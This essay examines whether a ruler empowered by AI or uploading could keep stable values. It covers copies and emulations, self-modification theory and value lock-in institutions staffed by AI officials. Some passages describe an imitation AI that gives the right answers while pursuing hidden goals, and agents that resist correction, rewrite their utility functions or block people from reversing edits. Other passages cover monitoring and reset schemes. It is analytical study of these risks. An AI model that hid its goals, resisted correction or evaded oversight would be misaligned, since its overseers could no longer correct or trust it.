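Ruling through copies of oneself works only if the copies get along, and identical values don't guarantee that. Some of what a person wants is impersonal, such as peace in the country, and two copies who want peace want the same thing. But much of what he wants is for himself. If the original wanted to live, to be comfortable and to be in charge, each copy wants these things for himself, and only one can be in charge. They would disagree even before their values drifted. The members of MacAskill's Politburo would also have reason to distrust one another, since they would all remember what Stalin did to his colleagues.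 *3. Uploading*, a post in a series on AI and ethics, describes uploads as competitors because humans have never been reliably on one another's side and their copies won't be either.

Drift would then add to the conflict. Suppose again that the correlation between a person's values now and ten years later is 0.8. If two copies changed independently for ten years, the correlation between their values would be 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. After fifty years it would be 0.11, the same as between one person's values a century apart. Copies running at 1,000 times normal speed would go through those fifty years in 18 days. If half of the variation in values between people is permanent, the correlation would not fall below 0.5. Copies who lived and worked in the same palace would grow apart more slowly than copies posted to different provinces.

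Shulman describes a way to avoid both problems with a group of related emulations that he calls a superorganism. Each member is ready to sacrifice itself for the group's shared aims, so it would agree to be deleted after a short time, before its values could diverge, and replaced by a fresh copy from the same saved state. Emulations that cared mainly about themselves would prefer to escape.

A selfish ruler might still want to found such a group. Shulman points out that someone who cares equally about two future copies will want them to care about each other as much as about themselves, since otherwise they may waste what she leaves them by fighting. So a ruler who cares only about himself has a reason to make copies who also care about each other, even though this would replace his selfishness, one of his strongest values.

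Uploading could also make the ruler more dangerous to everyone else. In Shulman's example, either of two opposing powers could destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's own population. Ordinary people would see that as a 90% chance of dying, while a superorganism of copies would see it as a temporary loss of staff, because new hardware could soon run replacements. A ruler whose copies thought this way could start a war that the original human ruler would have been too frightened to start, even if he had never cared much about the people it would kill.

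Hanson replied in a 2011 blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He thinks Shulman pictures a mind's values as a small file that takes almost no resources to include in every copy. In a large mind, values may not be separable from everything else it has learned. Copies that adapt to different jobs will also adapt their values, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of work. Keeping every copy close to one template would avoid this but make the copies less skilled, since the best all-round copy may be much worse at each job than a specialist, and there may be no easy way to merge the specialists back into one mind. Hanson would rather coordinate copies with property rights and contracts. Before being copied, an upload could agree to the terms on which each copy will live and end.

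Hanson is probably right that keeping copies' values the same would be hard. After eighty years, a copy who ran the secret police and one who ran the hospitals would probably want different things because their experiences had differed. His alternative, contracts, suits a ruler less well, because contracts need someone to enforce them, and in a state staffed by the ruler's copies, the enforcers are parties to the dispute. Hanson also assumes that copies will stick to terms their original accepted, but a copy due to be ended at an agreed time may change its mind as that time approaches. *Robin Hanson's Ems* (2016), a review on the blog Computational Complexity, expresses doubt that human emulations would be as rational as he expects.

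The values of a population of copies could also shift without any single copy changing much, because some kinds would be copied more than others. In Hanson's forecast, most wages go to copies of about 1,000 original people, who tend to be smart, hard-working, married, religious and cheerful early in the morning. The same could happen among one ruler's copies. Suppose one in a hundred has become slightly more ruthless, and the ruler copies the ruthless ones more because they get more done. If their number grows by 10% relative to the others in each round of copying, they would make up half of the total after about 48 rounds. If each round lasts a subjective month, this would take about a day and a half for copies running at 1,000 times normal speed.

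Shulman expects this kind of pressure to be strongest while many groups are still competing. Groups that refused a risky change to their minds could lose to groups that accepted it, and by the time one of them gained control, its members might have "quite inhuman values". A ruler who already controls everything is under less pressure and could choose to promote copies for kindness, but he would first have to notice that he had been promoting them for something else.

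### An AI trained to imitate the ruler

MacAskill mentions a substitute for uploading, in which Stalin trains an AGI to imitate his personality very closely. This would not require a brain scan or a map of the brain's wiring. Developers could train a language model on a ruler's letters, speeches and recorded meetings, and a ruler who expected to die before uploading worked might settle for that.

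The technical details matter a lot for the ruler's values, although *3. Uploading* says they "don't really matter much" and treats such a system as an upload if it is accurate enough. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. It could convincingly reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. If someone asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would probably invent one, whereas a true emulation would either remember or find that it had no such memory.

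The model would have to invent values in the same way. Where the records are full, it would learn what the ruler said, and rulers often say things they don't mean. An imitation trained on Stalin's public words might treat the 1936 Soviet constitution's promise of free speech as sincere. Where there are no records, as on whether a merged mind counts as one subject or two, it would have to draw on text by millions of other people and the preferences of the developers who rated its answers, so its values would be a mixture of theirs and the ruler's.

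An AI that imitates a ruler could also, like any AI trained by reward, give the right answers while pursuing some other goal. Training it on the ruler's words doesn't remove that risk. If the imitation then inherited the state, the ruler's subjects might think the old ruler was still in charge when a misaligned AI had taken over.

Better records would make an imitation of a ruler more accurate. He could record himself for thirty years, including his private conversations, and let the system question him about unusual cases until it predicted his answers well. An imitation made this way might be closer to his values than a faulty upload that kept all his memories but reproduced his dopamine system incorrectly. But his answers would show only what he thought he would do, at the age when he gave them. After his death, nobody could ask him whether the imitation was getting new cases right, and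 officials who wanted to know what he would have thought would probably ask the imitation.

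## Self-modification: how a chain of approved changes can end far away

An uploaded ruler is a file, and anyone who controls a file can edit it, so the ruler might change his values on purpose. Self-modification means deliberately changing one's own beliefs, desires or ways of thinking by direct intervention. People can already do this clumsily by changing their friends, choosing what to read or watch, meditating or taking drugs, as MacAskill notes in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*. He expects people will later be able to choose precisely what they believe and want. This is easiest to imagine for digital minds, but good enough neuroscience might allow it for biological ones too.

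In *Saving Machines From Themselves* (2002), Peter Suber asked whether you would trust yourself with the power to alter your own deep structure. One argument for trusting yourself is that you would never want to use that power on the things you care about most.

### Why an agent might refuse to change its goals

Stephen Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that a machine considering a change to its goals has to judge the change by the goals it has now. In a talk based on the paper, posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he gave the example of an agent that loves books and could acquire the goal of burning them. If the agent can look ahead, it will refuse the change because it expects the result to be burnt books, which it hates. A ruler who cares about the hungry should likewise refuse an edit that would make him stop caring, because more people would then go hungry. He could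 also use the same technology to repair accidental changes, so being able to edit himself might make his values more stable.

Omohundro allows three exceptions. Two are obscure. An agent might have a goal about its own stored goals, or might delete part of a very long list of goals to save space. The third, which he credits to Shulman, matters more for rulers. An agent in a conflict could give itself a real desire for revenge, even revenge that would harm the agent itself, and then show its enemies that it had this desire. They would be less likely to attack, so the change would serve its old goals.

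Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, formalized Omohundro's argument and found that whether it holds depends on how the agent plans. At each step in their model, the agent acts on the world and can also change the utility function or the decision rule it will use at the next step. Each step earns a score between 0 and 1. The agent adds up the scores it expects over all future steps, multiplying a score k steps away by γᵏ, where γ is a little less than 1, so later scores count for less. The paper compares three agents that calculate this total differently.

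| Agent | Scores the future by | Expects its later choices to follow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goals it will have by then | Either its present or its modified way of choosing | Gives itself goals that any outcome satisfies |
| Ignorant | Its present goals | Its present way of choosing | Is indifferent to modifying itself, and may do so harmfully |
| Realistic | Its present goals | Its modified way of choosing | Makes only harmless changes |

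Their example is a program that plays chess through a text interface and discovers a bug that lets it rewrite its utility function. If the program is hedonistic, it will give every outcome a score of 1, for a total of 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible. It will then have no incentive to win at chess, only to stop people from changing the function back. A realistic program would leave the bug alone because its current utility function rewards winning, and it would predict that its modified self would play badly.

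The proof for realistic agents goes one step at a time. Suppose the agent starts out choosing perfectly by its original goals. It would not replace itself with a successor that would do worse by those goals in some situation that might arise, because it would expect a lower total by those goals. The successor must therefore also choose perfectly by the original goals, and the same reasoning applies to every later one.

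This requires the agent to choose perfectly, to know what each modification will do to it, and to judge the result by its present goals. Everitt and colleagues also assume that the world responds the same way whether or not the agent has modified itself. That rules out Shulman's case, in which the enemy backs down because it has seen the modification.

Even an agent that meets all these conditions might tamper with the information it receives, because the theorem covers only changes to the agent itself. For example, a ruler who would never give up his wish for full granaries could still arrange to see only reports that they are full.

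Perfect goal preservation would not suit everyone who wants a good ruler, either. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist correction if its first goals were wrong, and will want to stop learning if learning would change its goals. Such a ruler, if he cared only about human hunger, might refuse to listen to an argument about animals because he foresaw that it would lead him to divert grain from people.

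### Which of these conditions a ruler meets

Human rulers do not have a single set of goals by which to judge every edit. A ruler may want to be merciful and also want people to fear him. After an assassination attempt, the wish to be feared may be stronger, and he could edit out his wish to be merciful. He would be judging by his present desires, as Omohundro's argument requires, but a month earlier he might have removed the wish to be feared instead.

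People also want to have different desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and wish he did not. Philosophers call such a wish a second-order desire. A jealous ruler who hates his jealousy could get rid of it without betraying anything he cares about. So a decent person has good reasons to use the technology, and cannot simply refuse ever to edit his desires.

People are also bad at predicting what their later selves will choose. Scott Alexander describes starting a computer game one evening, meaning to stop at midnight. At midnight he values the next ten minutes of play a lot and hardly minds losing ten minutes of sleep, so he plays until 12:10, when he faces the same choice, and he is still playing at sunrise. In the evening he makes the ignorant agent's mistake of expecting that at midnight he will choose as he would now. This is only an anecdote, but many people will recognise it.

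People can also reason like the hedonistic agent. Someone deciding whether to accept an edit may ask whether he will be glad of it afterwards. But his edited self will answer that question, and an edit can make him glad of almost anything.

A ruler who avoided most of these mistakes might still not be safe. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied agents that choose almost perfectly, so that the total they expect is never more than a small amount ε below the best available. For these agents the guarantee fails. After t − 1 steps, the loss in expected future value, judged by the original goals, can be as large as

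min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

The first term grows exponentially because the agent discounts the future. A disaster a century away hardly lowers the total the agent calculates today, so choosing it counts as a small error. Suppose a ruler values each year 5% less than the one before, so that γ is 0.95 and the best possible total is 20. If no error lowers the total he calculates at the time by more than 0.1, the loss could still reach 1 after 45 years and the full 20 after a little over a century.

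Tětek and colleagues describe the worst case and do not predict that real agents would do this badly. They also assume that the agent can make any change at any time and that nobody else can correct it. The second assumption fits an absolute ruler fairly well.

They have a more reassuring result for agents that choose perfectly but have slightly mistaken beliefs about the world. These agents lose some value, but the loss does not grow, because they see no benefit in changing themselves for the worse. The result does not apply to a ruler who misjudges what an edit will do to him, since agents in the model always know exactly what each change will turn them into.

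### Gandhi and the pills

In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), Alexander shows how small edits can add up. In his example, someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. Gandhi refuses, as Omohundro would expect, because he does not want people to die. Then someone offers him a million dollars to take a pill that would make him only 1% less reluctant to kill. He would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone, and the money could save lives, so he takes the pill. He then gets the same offer repeatedly.

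The original Gandhi might calmly decide to take five pills and stop. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill has only 95% of the original's reluctance to kill, and he is a little less worried about losing more. If each Gandhi is comfortable with a successor who is 5% more murderous than himself, this one will go on to 90% and the next will go further, until Gandhi is killing everyone he meets in the streets of Delhi.

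If Gandhi starts on the pills because he expects to stop at five, he is planning like the ignorant agent. A realistic Gandhi would foresee the whole series and refuse the first pill. That seems a waste of a million dollars, so Alexander suggests that Gandhi bind himself in advance. He could swear to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if he took a sixth. Alexander calls a limit like this a Schelling fence. Only Gandhi's commitment makes 95% special, and he must commit before he starts, because at 95% he would rather put the fence at 90%.

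A ruler would find such a fence harder to build. Gandhi's pills are all alike, so his friend can count them, but changes to a mind would come in many kinds. A ruler who had sworn not to reduce his compassion any further might tell himself that reducing his guilt was different. He would also need a friend he could not overrule. Barriers inside his own mind might be no more effective. Omohundro imagines an AI that feels sick at the thought of changing its own code. He expects it to treat the nausea as a problem to solve, perhaps by building another agent to do the thinking it cannot do itself.

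Gandhi knows that each pill makes him worse, but *Mahatma Armstrong CEVed to death*, a 2013 LessWrong post by Stuart Armstrong, describes a chain in which each step looks like moral progress. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is roughly what people would want if they knew more and were more like the people they wished to be.) The first Armstrong wants to be more altruistic. Later versions care about more and more kinds of things, and the seventh values objects in general and dislikes the destruction of any object.

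Commenters on the post disagreed about where the chain went wrong. One would have forbidden the first step, because "more altruism" is too vague, while another would have forbidden the last, because the earlier steps at least had reasons. Someone imagined an AI asking Armstrong for a general rule about which steps to forbid. In this scenario, he isn't clever enough to give one, so he asks the AI to make him a little smarter, and the AI then asks him for a rule about which upgrades are safe.

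Another commenter suggested simulating an argument between the first version and the seventh, and accepting the change only if the first was convinced. But the seventh might consider hypnosis an ethical way to persuade people. A simpler proposal would allow only two or three steps between a person and their improved self, which might be too few to reach anywhere horrifying. The same commenter would let the person change this limit if the improved self approved. That brings back Gandhi's problem, because each new self could allow itself a few more steps.

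### How small losses add up

If each edit preserves 99% of what remains of a ruler's original values, 0.99ⁿ of them remain after n edits. At one edit a year, he would have 95% of them left after five years, half after 69, 37% after a century and less than 1% after five centuries, although no single edit removed more than 1%.

This calculation treats values as a measurable quantity and counts a loss of kindness the same as a loss of interest in opera. Its most important assumption is that losses add up and are never reversed. If the edits instead pushed the ruler's values in random directions, many would partly cancel out, and a hundred edits of equal size would typically leave him only about ten edits' distance from where he began.

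He might also repair some of the damage. Suppose he loses 1% of his remaining original values with each edit but also recovers a fraction r of everything missing. The share he keeps then settles at r/(r + 0.01), so if he recovers 9% of what is missing each time, he will keep at least 90% however many edits he makes. But he has to want the missing values back, and once Gandhi is down to 60%, he may be content to stay there.

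A ruler who keeps only 37% of his values has not necessarily drifted, either. He might have removed his jealousy, snobbery and love of flattery, changes he would have fully approved of when he took power. But a ruler can drift even if each version of him approves of the next. In Alexander's story, every Gandhi approves of the Gandhi a few pills later, but the original would be horrified by the last.

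### Changes with no way back

Some changes remove the motive for reversing them. Such a change resembles what mathematicians call an absorbing state, which a process can enter but never leave. A ruler who removed his enjoyment of music would still have a reason to restore it, because he would still want to enjoy himself. If he removed his empathy, he would also lose most of his reasons for wanting it back, since they came from caring about other people. He might still want empathy for practical purposes, such as predicting what his ministers will do, but an AI could make those predictions for him.

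MacAskill gives examples in which a person deliberately makes a belief or loyalty permanent. A religious zealot might make himself so certain of his faith that no evidence could change his mind. A political extremist might make his preference for his party irrevocable to show how committed he is. Others might give in to social pressure to make their abhorrence of some unpopular view unshakeable. A person can also adopt a preference that includes wanting to keep it, such as wanting to obey a certain religious teacher and to go on wanting this. Nobody can argue him out of it if he has also lost the ability to take the argument seriously.

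Even a small chance of such a step becomes important over a very long reign. If a ruler has a 1% chance per century of entering an absorbing state, his chance of having entered one within 10,000 years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. At 0.1% per century, it is about 10%. An upload running at 1,000 times normal speed would live through those 10,000 years in ten calendar years.

The 1% is only an illustration, and a real ruler's chance probably would not stay constant. If half of all rulers would never take such a step and the other half had a 2% chance per century, the average chance in the first century would still be 1%, but only 43% of rulers would enter an absorbing state within 10,000 years. A ruler who had resisted for the first few thousand years would be more likely to be one who never would. An absorbing state could also be good, if a kind ruler made his kindness permanent.

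A ruler needs to agree to an irreversible change only once. A commenter on *Devils offers*, a LessWrong post, suggested a safeguard based on Windows XP. When someone changed the screen resolution, Windows XP restored the old setting after a few seconds unless the user confirmed the new one, in case the screen had become unreadable. Edits to a mind could expire in the same way unless the person confirmed them. This would protect a ruler from an edit that left him unable to respond, but a ruler who had removed his empathy could still respond and would probably confirm the change.

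Self-administered bliss could be another absorbing state, because nothing would seem wrong enough to a ruler in that state to make him want to stop. Omohundro recalls rats that pressed a button to stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains through implanted wires, and refused food and sex. A ruler could do something similar with an implant, or edit himself so that everything pleased him, as the hedonistic chess program does.

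How much this would harm his subjects depends on which of his other desires remained. Everitt and colleagues suggest that a hedonistic agent might end up caring only about surviving to enjoy its false rewards, which could make it hard to stop. Or it might not care whether anyone switched it off. A blissful ruler who wanted to survive might keep his secret police long after he had lost interest in everything else about his country. One who did not care about surviving might leave his AI systems to follow his last orders. In either case, his old values would guide the government only through any instructions he had left.

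### Whether a ruler would want such changes

The natural reply is that few people want to give up their humanity. Most people would refuse with disgust an operation to remove their love for their children, and being a dictator does not obviously change that. Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, takes a similar view in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (2026). He thinks that even most people we call bad would, after enough reflection, want a world full of flourishing beings. He accepts that some people might choose permanent bliss but would be surprised if most did.

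A commenter on Habryka's essay distinguished two kinds of desire. People want to watch films only as long as they enjoy them, but parents go on caring for their children even when it makes them miserable. Bliss could replace the films but not the children. The commenter guessed that the desire to dominate others is more like the desire for films. If so, a tyrant might accept the feeling of power instead of real power, which would be a relief to his subjects. But a ruler who cares deeply about people would be harder to tempt with bliss than one who cares mostly about his own pleasure, so the reply is least reassuring about the worst rulers.

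Habryka also argues that people in power need largely intact minds, because they could not otherwise do such competitive jobs. This is a good reason to think a ruler's mind would be largely intact when he took power, but a weaker reason to think it would still be so once he had no competitors and AI systems did most of the governing.

The reply is strongest against a sudden and obvious loss. But a ruler would seldom have to request such a loss, because it could follow from a request for relief from something unpleasant. Suppose he has ordered a massacre and cannot sleep. He might ask to feel less guilt without wanting to care less about people. But guilt is partly the pain of having hurt someone who matters, and an edit that dulled the pain might also make that person matter less to him. The edit would also make the next massacre easier to order, and because he would feel less guilt afterwards,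 he would be less likely to regret the edit.

A ruler who had spent four hundred years on routine work such as budget meetings would have a good reason to want to be less prone to boredom. A small change might make him more patient and conscientious. If he kept making such changes, he would come close to Yudkowsky's example of a mind that cannot be bored, without ever having to decide to become like that.

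A ruler who has to worry about assassins would be tempted to make himself less fearful. The change might make him kinder, since frightened rulers often kill people as a precaution. But it could also make him more willing to start a war, as an uploaded ruler could be if he had spare copies of himself. He might also find it harder to understand why his subjects were afraid of him.

Proof of loyalty is different because a ruler could want it even if he foresaw all its effects on him. Suppose five generals plan to take over the world with AI, and each fears that the others will betray him. If each made his loyalty to the group unshakeable and could verify that the others had too, they could trust one another. Each would be following his present goals, like the agent in Shulman's case that gives itself a desire for revenge. A sole ruler with no rivals would have nobody to convince, so the pressure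 to prove loyalty would be greatest before and during the seizure of power. The generals might therefore begin their reign unable to reconsider whether the group deserved their loyalty.

Nobody knows how often rulers would give in to these motives, because nobody has had the technology. Some would refuse, and others might listen to an AI adviser that warned them where an edit would lead. But the disgust people feel at the idea of losing their humanity is poor evidence that they would refuse an edit that helped them sleep better.

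## Ways to hold a ruler's values fixed

A ruler who foresaw that a series of edits could change his values might look for a way to prevent it while he still held them. The most detailed case that he could succeed is Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They argue that once AGI exists, people could build institutions that pursue almost any chosen values for at least millions of years. They say little about whether anyone would do so.

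Lock-in is a point after which some feature of the future, such as the values of those in power, is very unlikely to change. Finnveden and colleagues define it by what a very well-informed observer could predict. Before lock-in, even this observer would be unsure how the feature will turn out in the long run, and afterwards far fewer possibilities remain. They avoid defining lock-in as the point when change becomes almost impossible, because that depends on who counts as able to make the change. An absolute ruler could free his subjects tomorrow, but if he will never want to, their future is as settled as if he couldn't. They admit that their own definition treats a ruler who hastily fixed his first opinions the same as one who has thought for a thousand years and is now unlikely to change his mind.

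### Storing a mind

Written rules are a poor way to preserve values because they don't cover every new situation. Nobody can find out what the people who wrote the Bible would have thought about dilemmas that new technology has created. A stored mind could answer new questions, whether it was an upload of the ruler or an AI that had questioned him at length about difficult cases. Finnveden and colleagues mostly have AI in mind. They expect it to arrive before uploading, and they think an upload would keep a human's selfishness and instability.

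Keeping the file intact is a solved problem in principle. Suppose each bit has a 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ chance of flipping each day. After a million years, about one bit in 180 would have flipped, which would probably ruin a mind. If the computer instead keeps five copies of every bit and resets all five to the majority value once a day, an error survives only if at least three copies flip on the same day, which has a probability of about 10 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)³. The chance of a lasting error anywhere in a petabyte (8 × 10¹⁵ bits) over a million years is then about one in ten million. This assumes that the bits fail independently and that somebody replaces worn-out hardware. An earthquake could destroy all five copies together, so the owner would also keep the file in several places.

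But error correction protects only the stored file. A running mind can change its values by learning, even if the computer never makes a mistake. If designers could build an AI whose goals were separate from everything else it knew, storing the goals would be nearly enough to keep them fixed. Finnveden and colleagues don't rely on this, since an AI's values might be as mixed up with the rest of its mind as a human's are. Their other methods are meant for minds whose values may shift as they learn.

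### Waking an old copy

The ruler's institution could leave the stored mind switched off and wake a fresh copy whenever a hard question came up. The copy would learn what it needed to know, give its decision and be switched off. MacAskill, in his Forethought essay, compares this to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and asking them about the US Constitution, instead of having the Supreme Court interpret it.

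Drift can't build up from one decision to the next if a fresh copy, started from the same state, makes each decision. A mind that lost 1% of its remaining original values with each of a thousand decisions would have almost none left at the end. With fresh copies, the thousandth copy would have lost only 1%.

AI officials would do the everyday work, and the only motive they would need is to do what the woken copy would decide. Finnveden and colleagues think it is easier to check for this motive than to check whether each official shares a complicated set of values. An official with this motive would also ask the copy about strange cases. The institution could frequently reset its officials to a tested state, and those whose jobs required long experience would work under supervisors with less. Shulman, who described superorganisms that depend on similar resets, noted that an army and police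 force staffed this way could uphold either a liberal constitution or permanent totalitarian rule.

The weak point is how officials brief the copy. Suppose the ruler who cared about hunger stored her mind on the day she took power, and four centuries later her officials wake a copy to ask whether uploaded citizens are entitled to electricity. If they describe the uploads as citizens who will stop living without power, the copy will probably say yes. If they describe them as recordings of dead people, it may not. Both descriptions might be defensible, and whoever chose between them would decide the answer without changing the copy's values.

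Finnveden and colleagues would therefore wake many copies and give each the evidence and arguments in a different order. Some copies could advise on how to brief the others, and they could all discuss their conclusions. This should expose answers that depend on the wording. It helps less if every copy has to absorb four hundred years of history before it can understand the question, because the copies that answer will have had a long education that the original never had.

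### Votes and shared mistakes

If the copies still disagree, they can vote. Suppose each of five copies has a 10% chance of judging wrongly, and that their mistakes are independent. The majority is wrong only if at least three copies are wrong:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%

More copies would reduce this further, so voting is a good defence against random drift, but it does much less against a flaw that all the copies share. Suppose each copy still errs on 10% of questions, including 5% where a shared flaw misleads every copy. The majority of five is then wrong 5.1% of the time, and the majority of a thousand would still be wrong 5% of the time.

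Studies of today's AI systems suggest that shared mistakes are common even among models from different companies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one that most of a hundred people had given. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth with the formula

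n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer.

Better models may not fix this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the majority answer of fifteen models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one of the models was right for 98.4% of the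 questions.

Unlike questions about a ruler's values, those tests had answer keys. But copies of one ruler would be far more alike than models from different companies. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, Kohli's formula would make five copies worth 1.2 votes. If the ruler had always been quick to suspect critics of plotting, all five copies would be too. He could add judges who were less like him, such as old friends or rival philosophers, whose mistakes would be more independent of his. But their values would also be less like the ones he wanted to preserve.

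A commenter on the paper described how a shared flaw in reasoning could mislead a whole civilisation. In the example, the civilisation has locked in the aim of producing as much pleasure as possible, and fills its territory with matter designed for this purpose. One of its AI systems finds a seemingly convincing argument for a new design that would yield twice the pleasure from the same resources. The argument exploits a flaw that nearly all the civilisation's AIs share, and the new design actually maximises something else. Giving the AIs different briefings or taking majority votes would not help, because every AI that understood the argument would accept it. The civilisation would then produce something worthless by its own standard, even though its stored aim had not changed.

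One reply in the same discussion was that a civilisation can make its thinking more reliable in many ways, such as repeating it under different conditions and having many different people and AIs review each argument. That should catch most errors. Catching the rest depends on at least some reviewers not sharing the flaw that causes them, and nobody can know whether this is true of a flaw that nobody has discovered.

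### Telling drift from learning

Finnveden and colleagues also suggest having less-informed copies supervise better-informed ones, because a copy that has studied a question for ten years may have changed, while one that has heard only a short account of it probably hasn't. They list three signs that a mind has drifted. It may want something that plainly contradicts what the original said it valued. A less-informed copy that hears an accurate summary of what the mind now wants may be sure that the mind has broken a rule the copy never wanted broken. Or the mind's conclusions may depend on things that it agrees should not matter, such as the order in which it heard the arguments.

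But when a mind has learned new facts, it is hard to say which changes count as drift and which are a proper response to those facts. Finnveden and colleagues raise this puzzle and answer that it depends on the goal. In the earlier example, an adviser persuades a ruler who cares about hunger to care about hungry animals as well. She begins sending some of the grain to animals. Her officials wake the original copy and tell it, accurately, that she is feeding pigs while some people go short. The copy is appalled and vetoes the plan.

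If the copy had heard the whole argument, it might have agreed with her, since she would have accepted that argument when she took power. But it might also have agreed with a clever fallacy. A long briefing exposes the checker to whatever changed the ruler's mind, and one short enough to avoid this leads it to reject some good changes.

Better tools would help with part of this. If researchers could read an AI's internal computations, a supervisor could watch for a change of goals without hearing the argument that caused it. If the ruler were an upload, examiners could hold thousands of conversations with copies of her, some relaxed and some frightening. They could also alter the copies' brain chemistry or leave them for years in different simulated surroundings. Such methods could show that the ruler's values had changed, and perhaps when. They could not show whether she ought to have changed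 them by her original standards, unless those standards already settled the question.

### Keeping ideas out

An institution that feared drift enough could refuse to consider whatever caused it. If some argument regularly divided the copies or alarmed the less-informed ones, the institution could choose a safe but second-rate option and train simple AI systems to recognise and block the argument. It could also stop all philosophy, or stop new technology too, so that no unfamiliar questions arose. Finnveden and colleagues point out that even incoherent values could last if nobody was allowed to examine them.

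They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, partly because a society could remain stable while stagnating completely. Few people would want such a society, and it might not develop the means to leave Earth before the planet became uninhabitable. A ruler who also wanted growth and discovery would have to rely on the less certain methods.

The commenter who imagined the misled civilisation doubted that any filter could recognise every argument that exploits a flaw. The fatal argument in that example looks like engineering. New technology also raises philosophical questions. A ruler who approves uploading, for example, cannot avoid the question of what counts as a person. Someone replied with a proposal for extreme caution, in which most AIs would be confined to narrow jobs, a few could work on technology and none could work on anything resembling ethics, but added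 that this seemed a bad idea. The commenter also thought the losses a method caused mattered more than its feasibility, because a method that wasted 99% of the future's potential value would hardly count as preserving it.

### Things that last and still change

Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) that immortality is not enough to keep values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlast all their members, yet their values often change greatly. Software does not age, but its values change too, and "it consistently rots".

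This objection is strong against anyone who thinks a ruler's values would last just because the ruler did. It is weaker against Finnveden and colleagues, who add resets and checks because they don't trust immortality alone to preserve values. Firms and nations change largely because new people replace the old ones, and software changes because programmers alter it or the systems around it. If nobody has altered a forty-year-old program, it will still do exactly what it did, provided a machine can run it.

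People rarely want to run such a program, though, and they might not want to run a stored ruler either. Each century would lengthen the briefing that the original copy needed. Sooner or later an official would suggest saving a new master copy that already knew the last few centuries of history. The new master would contain whatever drift had occurred while it learned that history, and the next master would start from there. The losses that resets were supposed to prevent would then accumulate anyway, only more slowly.

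Hanson adds in *Shulman On Superorgs* that small groups, such as teams, tend to share values much more closely than large ones, such as nations. This is good evidence about groups of humans, whom nobody could copy or reset, but weaker evidence about an administration made up of copies.

Others argue that selection acts on anything able to alter itself. If a ruler's government keeps its methods fixed, its subjects will eventually find a weakness, much as prey evolve ways to escape a predator that never changes. If the government adapts, its values may change along with its methods. This argument depends on the assumption that a government can't change its methods without changing its aims, but a ruler could replace the palace locks every year and go on wanting the same things. Methods and aims are harder to separate in a human mind. An official who learns to deceive conspirators may become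 more deceitful in general, though resets would limit this. Error correction and resets would also reduce the differences that selection acts on.

The dilemma also holds only if the ruler's opponents can keep up. Finnveden and colleagues imagine a dominant institution with more loyal AI systems than there are people, so it could assign one to watch each person. Humans are not in much of an arms race with other mammals, because human methods change far faster than mammals evolve. A ruler with fast AI might outpace his subjects in a similar way.

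Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, thinks technology could remove many of the things that have kept societies changing, including death, natural disasters and governments' inability to monitor what goes on. He thinks competition between societies is the source of change most likely to remain. A ruler who froze everything could lose a war to an equally strong neighbour that kept improving. Competition might end if the first country to develop advanced AI gained the equivalent of centuries of progress over the others, if the great powers agreed to divide up space, or if settlements in space proved much easier to defend than to attack.

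So the methods probably suit a ruler of the whole world better than anyone else. Hanson doubts anyone will reach that position. He also expects even a dominant power to meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years, but that hardly matters to an argument about centuries.

### Whether a ruler would use these methods

A ruler has obvious reasons to want stability. MacAskill describes how it could grow in steps, with a government that is secure for ten years using that time to secure itself for another twenty, and then using those twenty to secure itself for forty. Finnveden and colleagues add that leaders might need measures to secure their rule in order to survive the upheaval AGI would bring, and that a very rich society could easily afford them. Karnofsky points out that a society that avoids lock-in can still choose it later, but may never get out once it has chosen it, even briefly.

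But these are mostly reasons to lock in power, and a ruler can do that without locking in his values. Finnveden and colleagues mention institutions that resist every change except those that certain people decide on. Most rulers would probably want such institutions, with themselves as the exception. AI officials would carry out the ruler's wishes faithfully for a thousand years, but nothing would stop those wishes from changing. The regime would be extremely stable, but it would depend entirely on the mind most exposed to flattery, enhancement and self-editing.

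To protect his original values, the living ruler would have to let an old copy of himself overrule him. He might agree to this on his first day, when he and the copy want the same things and he loses little by giving it a veto. Two hundred years later, the copy would know nothing of the time since it was made, and he would probably think of it as most people think of their nineteen-year-old selves. If his values had drifted, he would not want to obey it, and he could order his AI systems to delete it or to save his current mind as the new original.

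He could prevent this only by making the guards and the army loyal to the stored copy rather than to himself before he changed. This would be like Gandhi's promise to his friend, except that an army would enforce it. Finnveden and colleagues concede that perhaps almost nobody would build an institution whose goals they could not later change. A seizure of power is also a bad time to create a rival authority, even if the rival is a copy of the ruler.

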